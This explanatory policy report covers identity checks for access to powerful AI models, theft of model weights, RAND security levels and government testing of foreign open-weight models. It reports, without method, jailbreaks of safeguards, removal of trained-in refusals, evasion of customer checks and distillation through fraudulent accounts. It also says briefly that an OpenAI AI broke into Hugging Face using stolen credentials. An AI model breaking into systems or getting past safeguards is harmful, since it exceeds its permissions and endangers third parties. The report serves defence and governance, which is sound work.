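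Checks on people who rent computing power can show who is building a powerful model, but they reveal very little about who is using a finished one, because each user needs far less computing power than a developer.

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI chips, mainly large cloud providers, to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The checks would apply only to customers whose projects used about as much computing power as training the best models, which in 2023 meant a handful of customers. The provider would verify the customer and its owners, ask for a general description of the project, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding, or having strong ties to a country of concern.

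Providers already bill by the hour, so they could apply the threshold without looking at customers' data. For example, a chip that averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second performs about 1.4 × 10^18 in an hour. A customer renting 20,000 of these chips would take nearly five months to reach 10^26 operations, so the provider would have plenty of time to ask questions.

The purpose of a project is harder to check than its size. Training a model and running one for millions of users both take a lot of computing power, and some cloud services are designed so that the provider can't see what the customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants the chips connected, which tends to differ between training a model and running one. Structuring is also a risk. If a customer divided its work equally between four providers, each would see only a quarter of the total. The providers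 could catch this by comparing records, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

The Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024, when it proposed a rule requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would have covered every foreign account, however small, but no American ones. Egan and Heim's version seems better targeted, because it would exempt someone renting one small server but still catch a foreign military that used an American front company.

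The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reports on AI training. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill more like Egan and Heim's scheme. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Later federal efforts have concentrated on China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they might need an export license if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for military use, and it listed warning signs. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that customers use over the internet.

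### Customers who use a model

OpenAI introduced identity checks for security work in February 2026 with a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for clear criteria and automated checks over case-by-case decisions, because the company doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

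OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed in May. When a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses, but the version for verified defenders writes it. When the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, the verified version declines and offers to help check the user's own systems instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack. The model can't determine whether the user owns the website, so OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the customer.

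In August, OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table, based on OpenAI's help pages, shows the arrangement at the end of November.

| Access | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Ordinary help with secure coding, code review and patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on GPT-6 Sol and older models |
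| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Red with separate approval | Organizations that also pass a security setup | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

Individuals who apply for Blue must be adults with a paid plan. Persona, an identity verification company, checks their government ID and considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update. They also need a physical security key to log in, which makes it harder for anyone else to use the account. OpenAI asks organizations about their security expertise and the work they plan to do.

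The August test suggests that Blue adds very little for the riskiest work. With Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 percent of the advanced requests, barely more than without it. Blue is meant for routine defense, which the test didn't cover, so it may still be useful for that. But almost all of the dangerous help is in Red, where OpenAI checks the organization as well as the person.

Anthropic began with a much shorter list, its Project Glasswing partners. In August it promised wider access through its Cyber Verification Program, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. The program already gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on less capable models, and it now has three tiers and covers the newer Mythos models. Organizations on Anthropic's business plans can apply for any tier, while customers on plans such as Pro and Team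 can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the newest of these models is available only to vetted organizations because of its abilities in biology as well as cybersecurity.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access policies have become more alike. Anthropic started with a hand-picked group and now takes applications. OpenAI's program was more open at first, but it no longer lets individuals apply for its most permissive tier.

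### How deep the checks should go

A sensible rule is to check customers more closely the more a version of the model would add to the tools they can already get. Most people use a model for ordinary work with the safeguards on, and they shouldn't need to prove anything. For sensitive work, such as analyzing malware, the developer should know who the customer is. For the least restricted versions, the developer should also know where the customer works, what they plan to do, and whether they have permission to attack the systems they want to test.

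These checks serve different purposes. Knowing a person's identity lets a company ban the person, not just the account, and deters people who fear being traced. But a criminal with a valid passport can pass an identity check. An employer can confirm that a project exists, keep its own records, and be held responsible for what its staff do.

OpenAI's tiers follow this principle fairly closely. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI is working on reducing refusals on Astra for Blue customers too. The best reason to do this would be evidence that Astra's abilities had become less rare, such as a test showing that a free open-weight model could do the same things. Without such evidence, a company might widen access because customers complained, or keep it narrow long after the checks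 had stopped preventing any harm.

Strict checks at the top tier are worthwhile only if passing them is easier than breaking the public version's safeguards. UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, and someone who can do the same has no reason to apply for Daybreak and show a passport.

The right check also varies by field. People who work with dangerous pathogens nearly always belong to an institution with a laboratory and safety staff, so requiring such an affiliation excludes few legitimate users. The same requirement would exclude many skilled security researchers who work freelance or as volunteers.

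### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on users' nationality, which developers don't usually know. An account may show an email address, a payment card and an internet address, which can suggest where someone is but don't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American colleague. With business customers, the developer may know the company but not its employees. Even asking for ID wouldn't have settled every case, because an American driver's license doesn't prove citizenship.

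Anthropic also had too little time to collect passports from the users of a popular product, since Quartz put the notice at roughly 90 minutes. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quick, but it would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States and anyone abroad who disguised their location, so Anthropic could be sure of excluding every foreign national only by cutting off all users.

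When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a better classifier but no nationality check, so the same order would probably shut down a public model again.

Restricting Mythos 5 by country was easier because its customers were organizations that Anthropic had already vetted. But American companies can employ foreign nationals, so approving only American companies doesn't enforce a rule about individuals' nationality.

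Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and many maintainers of the open-source software that American companies depend on are foreign. Officials worried about a particular foreign government would learn more by asking who owns and funds the organization that wants access.

### Illustration: a million applicants

Even an accurate check can flag mostly harmless people when very few applicants are malicious. Suppose a million people apply for access, 100 of them are malicious, and the check catches 90 percent of the malicious applicants but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It will flag 90 malicious people and almost 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 223 of those flagged is malicious.

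The results are very different if the company checks only people who apply for a more sensitive tier. In the right-hand column, 10,000 people apply, including 50 of the malicious ones. The other 50 stay on the public version, with its safeguards on.

| | Check everyone | Check only the sensitive tier |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious people among them | 100 | 50 |
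| Harmless people flagged | 19,998 | 199 |
| Malicious people flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Malicious people missed | 10 | 5 |
| Share of flagged people who are malicious | 0.4% | 18% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but its results are better in the second because malicious people make up a larger share of applicants for the sensitive tier. At half an hour per case, reviewing all the flagged cases would take about 10,000 hours in the first column, or a year's work for five full-time employees. In the second, it would take about 122 hours, or three weeks' work for one.

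A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, and anyone refused should be able to appeal. But appeals let some malicious people through. Suppose reviewers check every flagged case in the first column and clear 95 percent of the harmless people and, by mistake, 10 percent of the malicious ones. The number of harmless people refused falls from about 20,000 to 1,000, while the number of malicious people with access rises from 10 to 19. That is a good trade if access means the model declines slightly fewer requests, but it could be a bad one if access means a model like GPT-6 Cyber, so appeals should be stricter for the more powerful tiers.

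OpenAI's current process is weak on appeals. An applicant who fails verification may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks. OpenAI also removed some Blue customers' access because of its own technical error, apologized, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person describes being refused even though Persona had accepted their documents. A few complaints don't show how common this is, and OpenAI has a good reason not to explain its checks in detail to people who may be trying to get around them. It could still tell applicants whether the problem was an unreadable document, their region or a suspected risk.

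### Getting around the checks

People can evade customer checks by using a stolen identity or by buying access from someone who has already passed them. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form for organizations that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

Some rules make verification harder to evade. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, so nobody can use one stolen passport to verify many accounts. It also bans Daybreak customers from reselling access or passing it on to their own customers. People who use Claude through Microsoft's cloud service or another company's app apply through Anthropic's own verification portal, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely on those companies to vet them.

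A person whom one company refuses can also try another. If five developers each ran the check in the example and made their mistakes independently, a malicious person who applied to all five would have a 41 percent chance of being approved by at least one, compared with 10 percent at a single company. People on the OpenAI forum tried other companies for legitimate reasons, and some reported that Anthropic had approved them. Developers could warn each other about customers they had caught misusing a model. They should be more careful about sharing suspicions, because one company's false alarm could then shut a harmless researcher out everywhere.

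A competitor can also copy a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily make in a few weeks.

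The questions used to copy a model can be ordinary, so checking only people who ask for sensitive help won't catch the copying. High volume is a better trigger for checks, as are signs that many accounts belong together, such as shared payment details or similar requests at the same times. This is a reason for some exceptions to the rule that ordinary users shouldn't have to prove anything. OpenAI already asks some of them for ID and, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, doesn't exempt anyone it asks. A developer could instead let people who don't want to show ID keep using the model at a lower volume, which would be enough for most of them but of little use to someone trying to copy it.

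### Privacy

Identity checks create records that someone can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. A list of security researchers would be especially attractive to a foreign intelligence service. Developers could reduce the risk by having the verification company report the result to them and then delete the ID documents.

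Monitoring also requires records. Anthropic says an earlier version of its program required customers to let it keep their data, so customers whose agreements barred it from keeping any had to set up a separate workspace. OpenAI warned in April that customers whose use it couldn't see might get only limited access to its more permissive models. But records of security work can describe unfixed flaws in the customer's own systems, so a careful company may prefer using a weaker model to letting the provider keep those records.

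### Who gets left out

Every requirement excludes some legitimate users. A freelance researcher can't apply for Daybreak Red, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them.

Small hospitals and utilities have a further problem because they often hire outside firms to handle their security. OpenAI bans passing access to customers, which makes it harder for criminals to get access but also stops these firms from using ordinary Daybreak access on their clients' behalf. OpenAI offers a separate partner program for this, which may matter more to an organization with no security staff than being able to apply for access itself.

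Government involvement in deciding who gets access also raises concerns. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted roughly 100 organizations with approved access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. She warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order lets an intelligence agency help decide who gets early access. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute broadly supports the order but was also worried by its vagueness, PBS reported.

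Early access to a new model helps a company's business as well as its defenses. A security company that gets the model a month before its rivals can find more flaws, impress more customers, and win contracts unrelated to protecting the country. When officials approved GPT-5.6's customers one by one, each approval also gave the customer a small commercial advantage, whether or not officials intended it.

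### Published criteria for trusted partners

Executive Order 14409 lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners" for early access but doesn't define who qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposes that NIST publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. Companies and the public would comment on a draft first. The FAS suggests four criteria:

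- The organization contributes to critical infrastructure and can name a specific job that early access would help it do.
- It has enough security to protect its access to the model.
- The commercial advantage it gains is in proportion to the public benefit.
- It takes responsibility for overseeing and logging its use.

An organization could be a customer of the developer, but it couldn't be chosen for that reason. The government would review partners periodically. The FAS estimates that writing the criteria would cost $2.5 million and that maintaining them might cost less than $1 million a year.

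It cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a warning. CISA set up the collaborative in 2021 to work with companies on security but never published clear criteria for joining, and the first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. CISA's own advisory committee later told the agency to be clearer about who could join and how.

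The proposal would cost little and would let a water utility find out whether it qualified and what it would have to improve. The criterion on commercial advantage would be the hardest to apply, since nobody can know in advance how much business a company will gain or how many attacks it will prevent. Officials could replace it with something they can check, such as a promise to report flaws in other people's software within a set number of days.

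The criteria on mission and security could also conflict. A rural hospital has a strong reason to want early access but may be unable to protect it, while a large bank can easily protect it but needs the help less. If officials apply both criteria strictly, they will admit roughly the same large companies that joined CISA's collaborative. They could avoid this by letting a hospital qualify through a security firm that meets the security standard on its behalf, and by publishing how many small organizations got help this way.

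## Matching laboratory security to model capability

OpenAI requires organizations to complete a security setup before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Someone who stole the model's weights could skip the application, run the model without its classifiers and give anyone copies, which nobody could get back. OpenAI couldn't monitor the thief's requests or cut off access by suspending an account. A theft would therefore undo the release decision, the safeguards and the customer checks.

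The refusals that a developer trains into a model come with the weights, but removing them takes little skill or money. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that by September, people had published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. A thief could do the same to a stolen model in private.

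### How thieves could get the weights

The US research organization RAND (2024) counted 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. Most involve outside hackers, insiders or suppliers.

Outside hackers can get into a laboratory's systems through a software flaw or a stolen password, and their chances depend heavily on who they are. RAND estimated that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states have a more than 80 percent chance.

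Insiders already have access, so a criminal or a foreign government may find it easier to bribe or threaten one than to break in. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, said that some researchers still kept model weights on their own laptops, though he expected developers to move all weights into data centers.

Developers get their chips, cloud servers and much of their software from suppliers, so even a developer with excellent security can install a compromised update. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, puts supply chains first on its list of security problems.

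The developer's own AI agents could become another route for a security breach. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the startup Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). An agent with those skills and access to internal systems needs some of the same restrictions as a human employee.

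The size of model weights gives defenders one advantage. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. A thief could send that out in 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need three months at 1 megabit per second. A developer that limits the rate of outgoing traffic from the servers holding the weights therefore has much longer to notice a theft. The limit would not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

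### RAND's five security levels

In the same 2024 study, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed the scale that most of the field now uses. It has five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
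| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Off-the-shelf security is enough for RAND's level 1, while level 5 requires isolating the network and taking some measures that were not yet feasible in 2024. RAND listed steps that developers could take within a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people use the weights, and found that none of these steps was widespread. It intended the levels as benchmarks rather than legal requirements.

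RAND has since turned part of the scale into something closer to a checklist. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from a NIST catalog, to counter the 31 most feasible kinds of attack. RAND estimates that a developer could put them in place within 6 to 12 months. An auditor can check these controls much more easily than a general claim to be secure against organized crime.

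Level 5 has also become more practical, at least for running a finished model. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported that, according to the study, existing methods probably couldn't secure future models that had to use the internet. The design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) largely avoids this problem by removing most of the connection. It uses devices that let data travel in only one direction, keeps the software fixed and restricts who can enter. RAND thinks developers could build such a center today with proven technology. It would suit an intelligence agency, but not a chatbot with millions of users or a research team that changes its training software every day.

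Like model weights, the methods that make models better are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five levels to these methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Someone can pass on a method in a short conversation or read it off a screen, so a limit on outgoing traffic doesn't help. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow the practices that the lower levels require.

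### How secure the leading laboratories are

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with security assessments, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below level 3. Security at that level should keep out most criminals but not a capable state. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

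However, it fits what Anthropic has published about itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Level 3 includes insiders, so "slightly below" seems about right. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

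Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, agreed that they were "not even fully" at level 3. OpenAI responded that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A company can have several layers and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service, so OpenAI's response doesn't contradict the rating.

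### From a test result to a security level

The scale lets officials turn a finding about a model into a security requirement by asking who would want to steal the model. For example, UK AISI measured GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in November 2026. The model broke into the simulated Zero Energy network in all 12 runs it completed, at a typical cost of $168 per run.

| Possible thief | What it would gain | Level needed |
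|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Attacks far beyond their own skill | 1 |
| Cybercrime group | Thousands of cheap attacks on companies | 3 |
| Dishonest employee | Money from selling a copy | 3 |
| State agency, as a routine target | More attacks than its own staff could run | 4 |
| State agency, as a top priority | An ability it can't get any other way | 5 |

A cybercrime group would want this model, since one large ransom could pay for the thousand attempts. That makes level 3 the minimum. States would want it too, even though they already employ skilled hackers, and stealing it would save them the billions of dollars it takes to train such a model. Anthropic quotes Vice President Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes have already stolen AI to strengthen their militaries and intelligence services. Level 4 therefore seems right for Astra, given the Zero Energy result.

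A second finding could raise the requirement to level 5. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A model that could decrypt those messages might become the top target of a state that has stored years of them. The decryption method might also fit on a few pages, and the developer would then have to protect its notes as carefully as the model's weights.

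The security requirement can drop again once a free open-weight model can hack as well as Astra, because criminals then have little reason to steal Astra. In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months. The encryption risk would last longer, because moving to stronger encryption doesn't protect messages that somebody has already collected.

If the leaked rating is right, OpenAI's security is one or two levels below what this reasoning requires. Officials could ask it to keep the weights in fewer places or to delay its next model. They could also decide that the model's benefits justify the risk, but they should know about the gap when they do.

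The reasoning is slightly different for biology because the person who would do harm with the model may not be the person who steals it. RAND (2026) distinguishes lone individuals, who may give up if they can't get materials and information, from well-funded groups and state programs, which are harder to stop. A model that explains laboratory work would help a lone individual most, but such a person probably couldn't break into Anthropic. However, an angry employee could steal the weights and post them online, where the lone individual could download them. The security level should therefore depend on the most capable thief who might leak the model, even if the eventual user is an amateur.

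### Why the decision has to come before training ends

Officials usually learn what a model can do by testing it when it is finished or nearly finished. By then its weights are worth stealing. Developers also save copies during training, and a late copy may be almost as capable as the final model.

Suppose training ends on 1 June, and on 1 July testers report that the model needs level 3 security. If the developer starts upgrading its security then and takes nine months, the middle of RAND's range, it finishes the following April. By then the weights will have been underprotected for ten months, and an open-weight model may well have matched the model's capabilities. To be ready by 1 June, the developer would have had to start the previous September. Level 4 or 5 would probably take longer.

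The security level therefore has to be based on a forecast. Forecasters can use the planned training compute and the previous model's abilities, which are known early, and testers can examine copies of the new model from partway through training. The forecasts should include a margin because they can be too low, as UK AISI's was when it expected no model to solve Zero Energy in 2026. If a forecast is too high, the next model will probably need the extra security anyway, which limits the waste.

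OpenAI seems to have made its security decision in the middle of training. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that the company found Astra extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. A few weeks is enough to fix known weaknesses, but by RAND's estimate, building level 3 security from scratch takes far longer.

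### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay and said that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the time was primarily for improving the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend.

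Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, which should help against both hackers and insiders. It is replacing outside software with its own, which reduces the risk from suppliers. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to the dozens it moved earlier.

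Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell how much safer this made the weights without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei described the number as typical of what AI is finding across the industry. If so, other developers either have a similar number of issues to fix or have already fixed them.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is roughly 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-12-month lead. If a Chinese laboratory that stole the weights would catch up completely, the delay would have to cut the chance of theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the size of the lead, to save as much expected lead as it uses up.

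That is a lot to expect from six weeks of work. But the calculation leaves out the alignment work, the harm a thief could do with the model, and the protection that later models will get from the same clusters. With those included, the delay looks reasonable. The calculation also shows that few companies would accept the delay if they cared only about staying ahead.

### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health rules

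In other industries too, a company that pays for security bears the whole cost while the public gets much of the benefit. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined how American rules deal with this problem in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care, electricity and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

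They concluded that a security regime needs four elements, and that companies comply less when one of them is weak.

| Element | What happened where it was weak |
|---|---|
| Leadership with authority, staff and expertise | The health-data regulator lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose |
| Clear security requirements | The chemical program went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance |
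| Independent verification | The Pentagon let contractors vouch for themselves, then found in 2019 that some lacked basic login protection |
| Enforcement | Some electricity companies did not fully follow grid standards while they were voluntary |

Few of the people interviewed for the study worked at AI laboratories at the time, and there was too little public data on security results to show which regime worked best. The study provides better evidence about how security regimes fail than about which one to copy.

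Of the lessons from defense contracting, the one about verification probably applies most directly to AI companies. Contractors had a strong reason to tell the Pentagon that they were secure, and AI companies have the same reason. It would be better for government hackers to test AI companies' security by trying to break in, as they already do for some defense contractors, than for the public to rely on a newspaper report citing two unnamed people.

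The chemical rules are also a useful model. They applied only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. The government gave those sites security goals, let each one write a plan to meet them, and reviewed the plan. An AI version could apply to models above a capability threshold and use a RAND security level as the goal. The small number of frontier developers would make this easier, because inspectors could get to know each one. A good design doesn't guarantee that a program lasts, however, and Congress let the chemical program's authority expire in 2023.

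Mitch and colleagues sketch a mandatory regime for AI triggered by training compute. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to plan for attacks by states, report security breaches within 72 hours and undergo government break-in tests. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, and the regulator could suspend training. A regulator could use compute to set an initial security level before training starts, and raise it if the developer's previous model did unexpectedly well on capability tests.

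The study also considers security standards for companies that sell to the government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation. It rates the mandatory regime as the best for security and compliance but also the most burdensome. Voluntary cooperation would burden companies the least but also improve security the least.

### What governments offer and require now

American federal policy is closest to voluntary cooperation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies.

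The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defenses together, helping to vet staff, improving the physical and cyber security of data centers, and doing research that companies can't do alone. These are sensible offers. A company can buy physical security, but it can't find out by itself which foreign agency is trying to recruit its engineers. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would benefit from this kind of classified information.

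The memorandum doesn't require any laboratory to accept help or to reach a particular level of security. It tells agencies to write baseline AI security practices, but only for the government's own national security work. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but lets them choose the level of protection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic wrote one framework for the California law and keeps a separate policy of its own. This may be innocent, since a company might not want every internal ambition to become a legal promise. But officials who read only the SB 53 framework could misunderstand how the company makes decisions.

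The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to matching security to capability. Companies that sign its safety chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, taking into account their models' expected capabilities. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly level 3. Whether it also covers foreign intelligence services depends largely on whether the company expects them to attack.

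### Slower research and higher barriers

Better security slows research. Rosen's examples are isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. An engineer who once tested an idea in an afternoon might have to wait days for permission. A developer can avoid some of this slowdown by putting its most dangerous models in a restricted cluster without adding restrictions to other work. Anthropic has started with this approach, but plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its methods.

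Small companies struggle more with security rules. Mitch and colleagues report that many companies with fewer than 50 employees called the rules for defense contractors a serious barrier, and that some gave up on defense work. Large developers could even come to favor strict rules for this reason. Basing the requirement on model capability avoids most of the problem, since few small companies train models that a foreign state would want to steal. A small company that did train one would need the same protection as OpenAI, but it could rent space in a secure data center instead of building its own.

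Security rules also make little sense for a model whose developer plans to publish the weights. If a government allows the publication of a model dangerous enough to need level 4 protection, any attacker can download the weights without having to steal them.

### Government agencies as targets

Whenever companies report information about their models to the government, thieves have another place to steal it from. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

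Some of this information would be nearly as useful to an attacker as the weights. A list of working universal jailbreaks would let someone misuse a model without stealing it. Under the mandatory regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch, developers would send one agency their security plans, vulnerability scans and quarterly reports on attempted break-ins. A spy who got into that agency could read about the weak points of every major laboratory.

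Agencies may also hold copies of models. Memorandum-11 directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department to start exchanging data and models across their secure networks. If a laboratory has to meet level 4 but an agency keeps the same model at level 3, a thief will target the agency's copy.

The simplest way for a government agency to protect sensitive information about a model is to collect less of it. Testers can often use a model on the developer's own servers, so their agency never needs the weights. Inspectors can read a security plan at the laboratory and take away only their conclusions. An agency that does need a copy should protect it at least as well as the developer must, and let the same outside team try to break into both the agency's systems and the developer's.

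## Models that pre-release review misses

A pre-release review begins when a developer brings officials a model it plans to release. Chinese companies don't do this, and an American company has little reason to if it plans to use the model only internally. Officials can also test a model thoroughly and still miss capabilities that appear later, when its developer improves it or when a thousand copies work together.

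### Open-weight models from abroad

The Chinese company Z.ai didn't need American approval to publish GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and no American order could have recalled the copies people downloaded. But officials can test such a model as soon as it appears.

For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after the model's release. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. To check their setup, they reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. They then compared GLM-5.2 with American models running without classifiers and other outer safeguards.

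| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, including partial progress towards an exploit | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive, hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public programming problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, private programming problems | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

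CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on public programming problems but 36 points behind on private ones. The gap may have widened because GLM-5.2 had seen some of the public problems in training, or because the private test is harder. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

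GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI didn't test a version with the refusals removed, although that is the version a serious attacker would use.

CAISI has tested several Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

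Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published test results on 23 July, before the weights were due. According to NIST, Kimi K3 didn't gain full control of the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a fuller test on a self-hosted copy, which was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

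Tests like these are useful even with only four days' warning. Defenders can learn which attacks anyone can now attempt, and officials can learn whether holding back an American model still prevents any harm. Testers also don't need an agreement with the developer. Once they have the weights, nobody can withdraw their access, and they can repeat the tests whenever they have better tools.

Governments can also restrict who uses foreign models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report with 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. An order made public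 in October had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

These limits could protect an agency from a model with hidden flaws and keep the country from depending on a rival's technology, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading the model and using it to attack a hospital.

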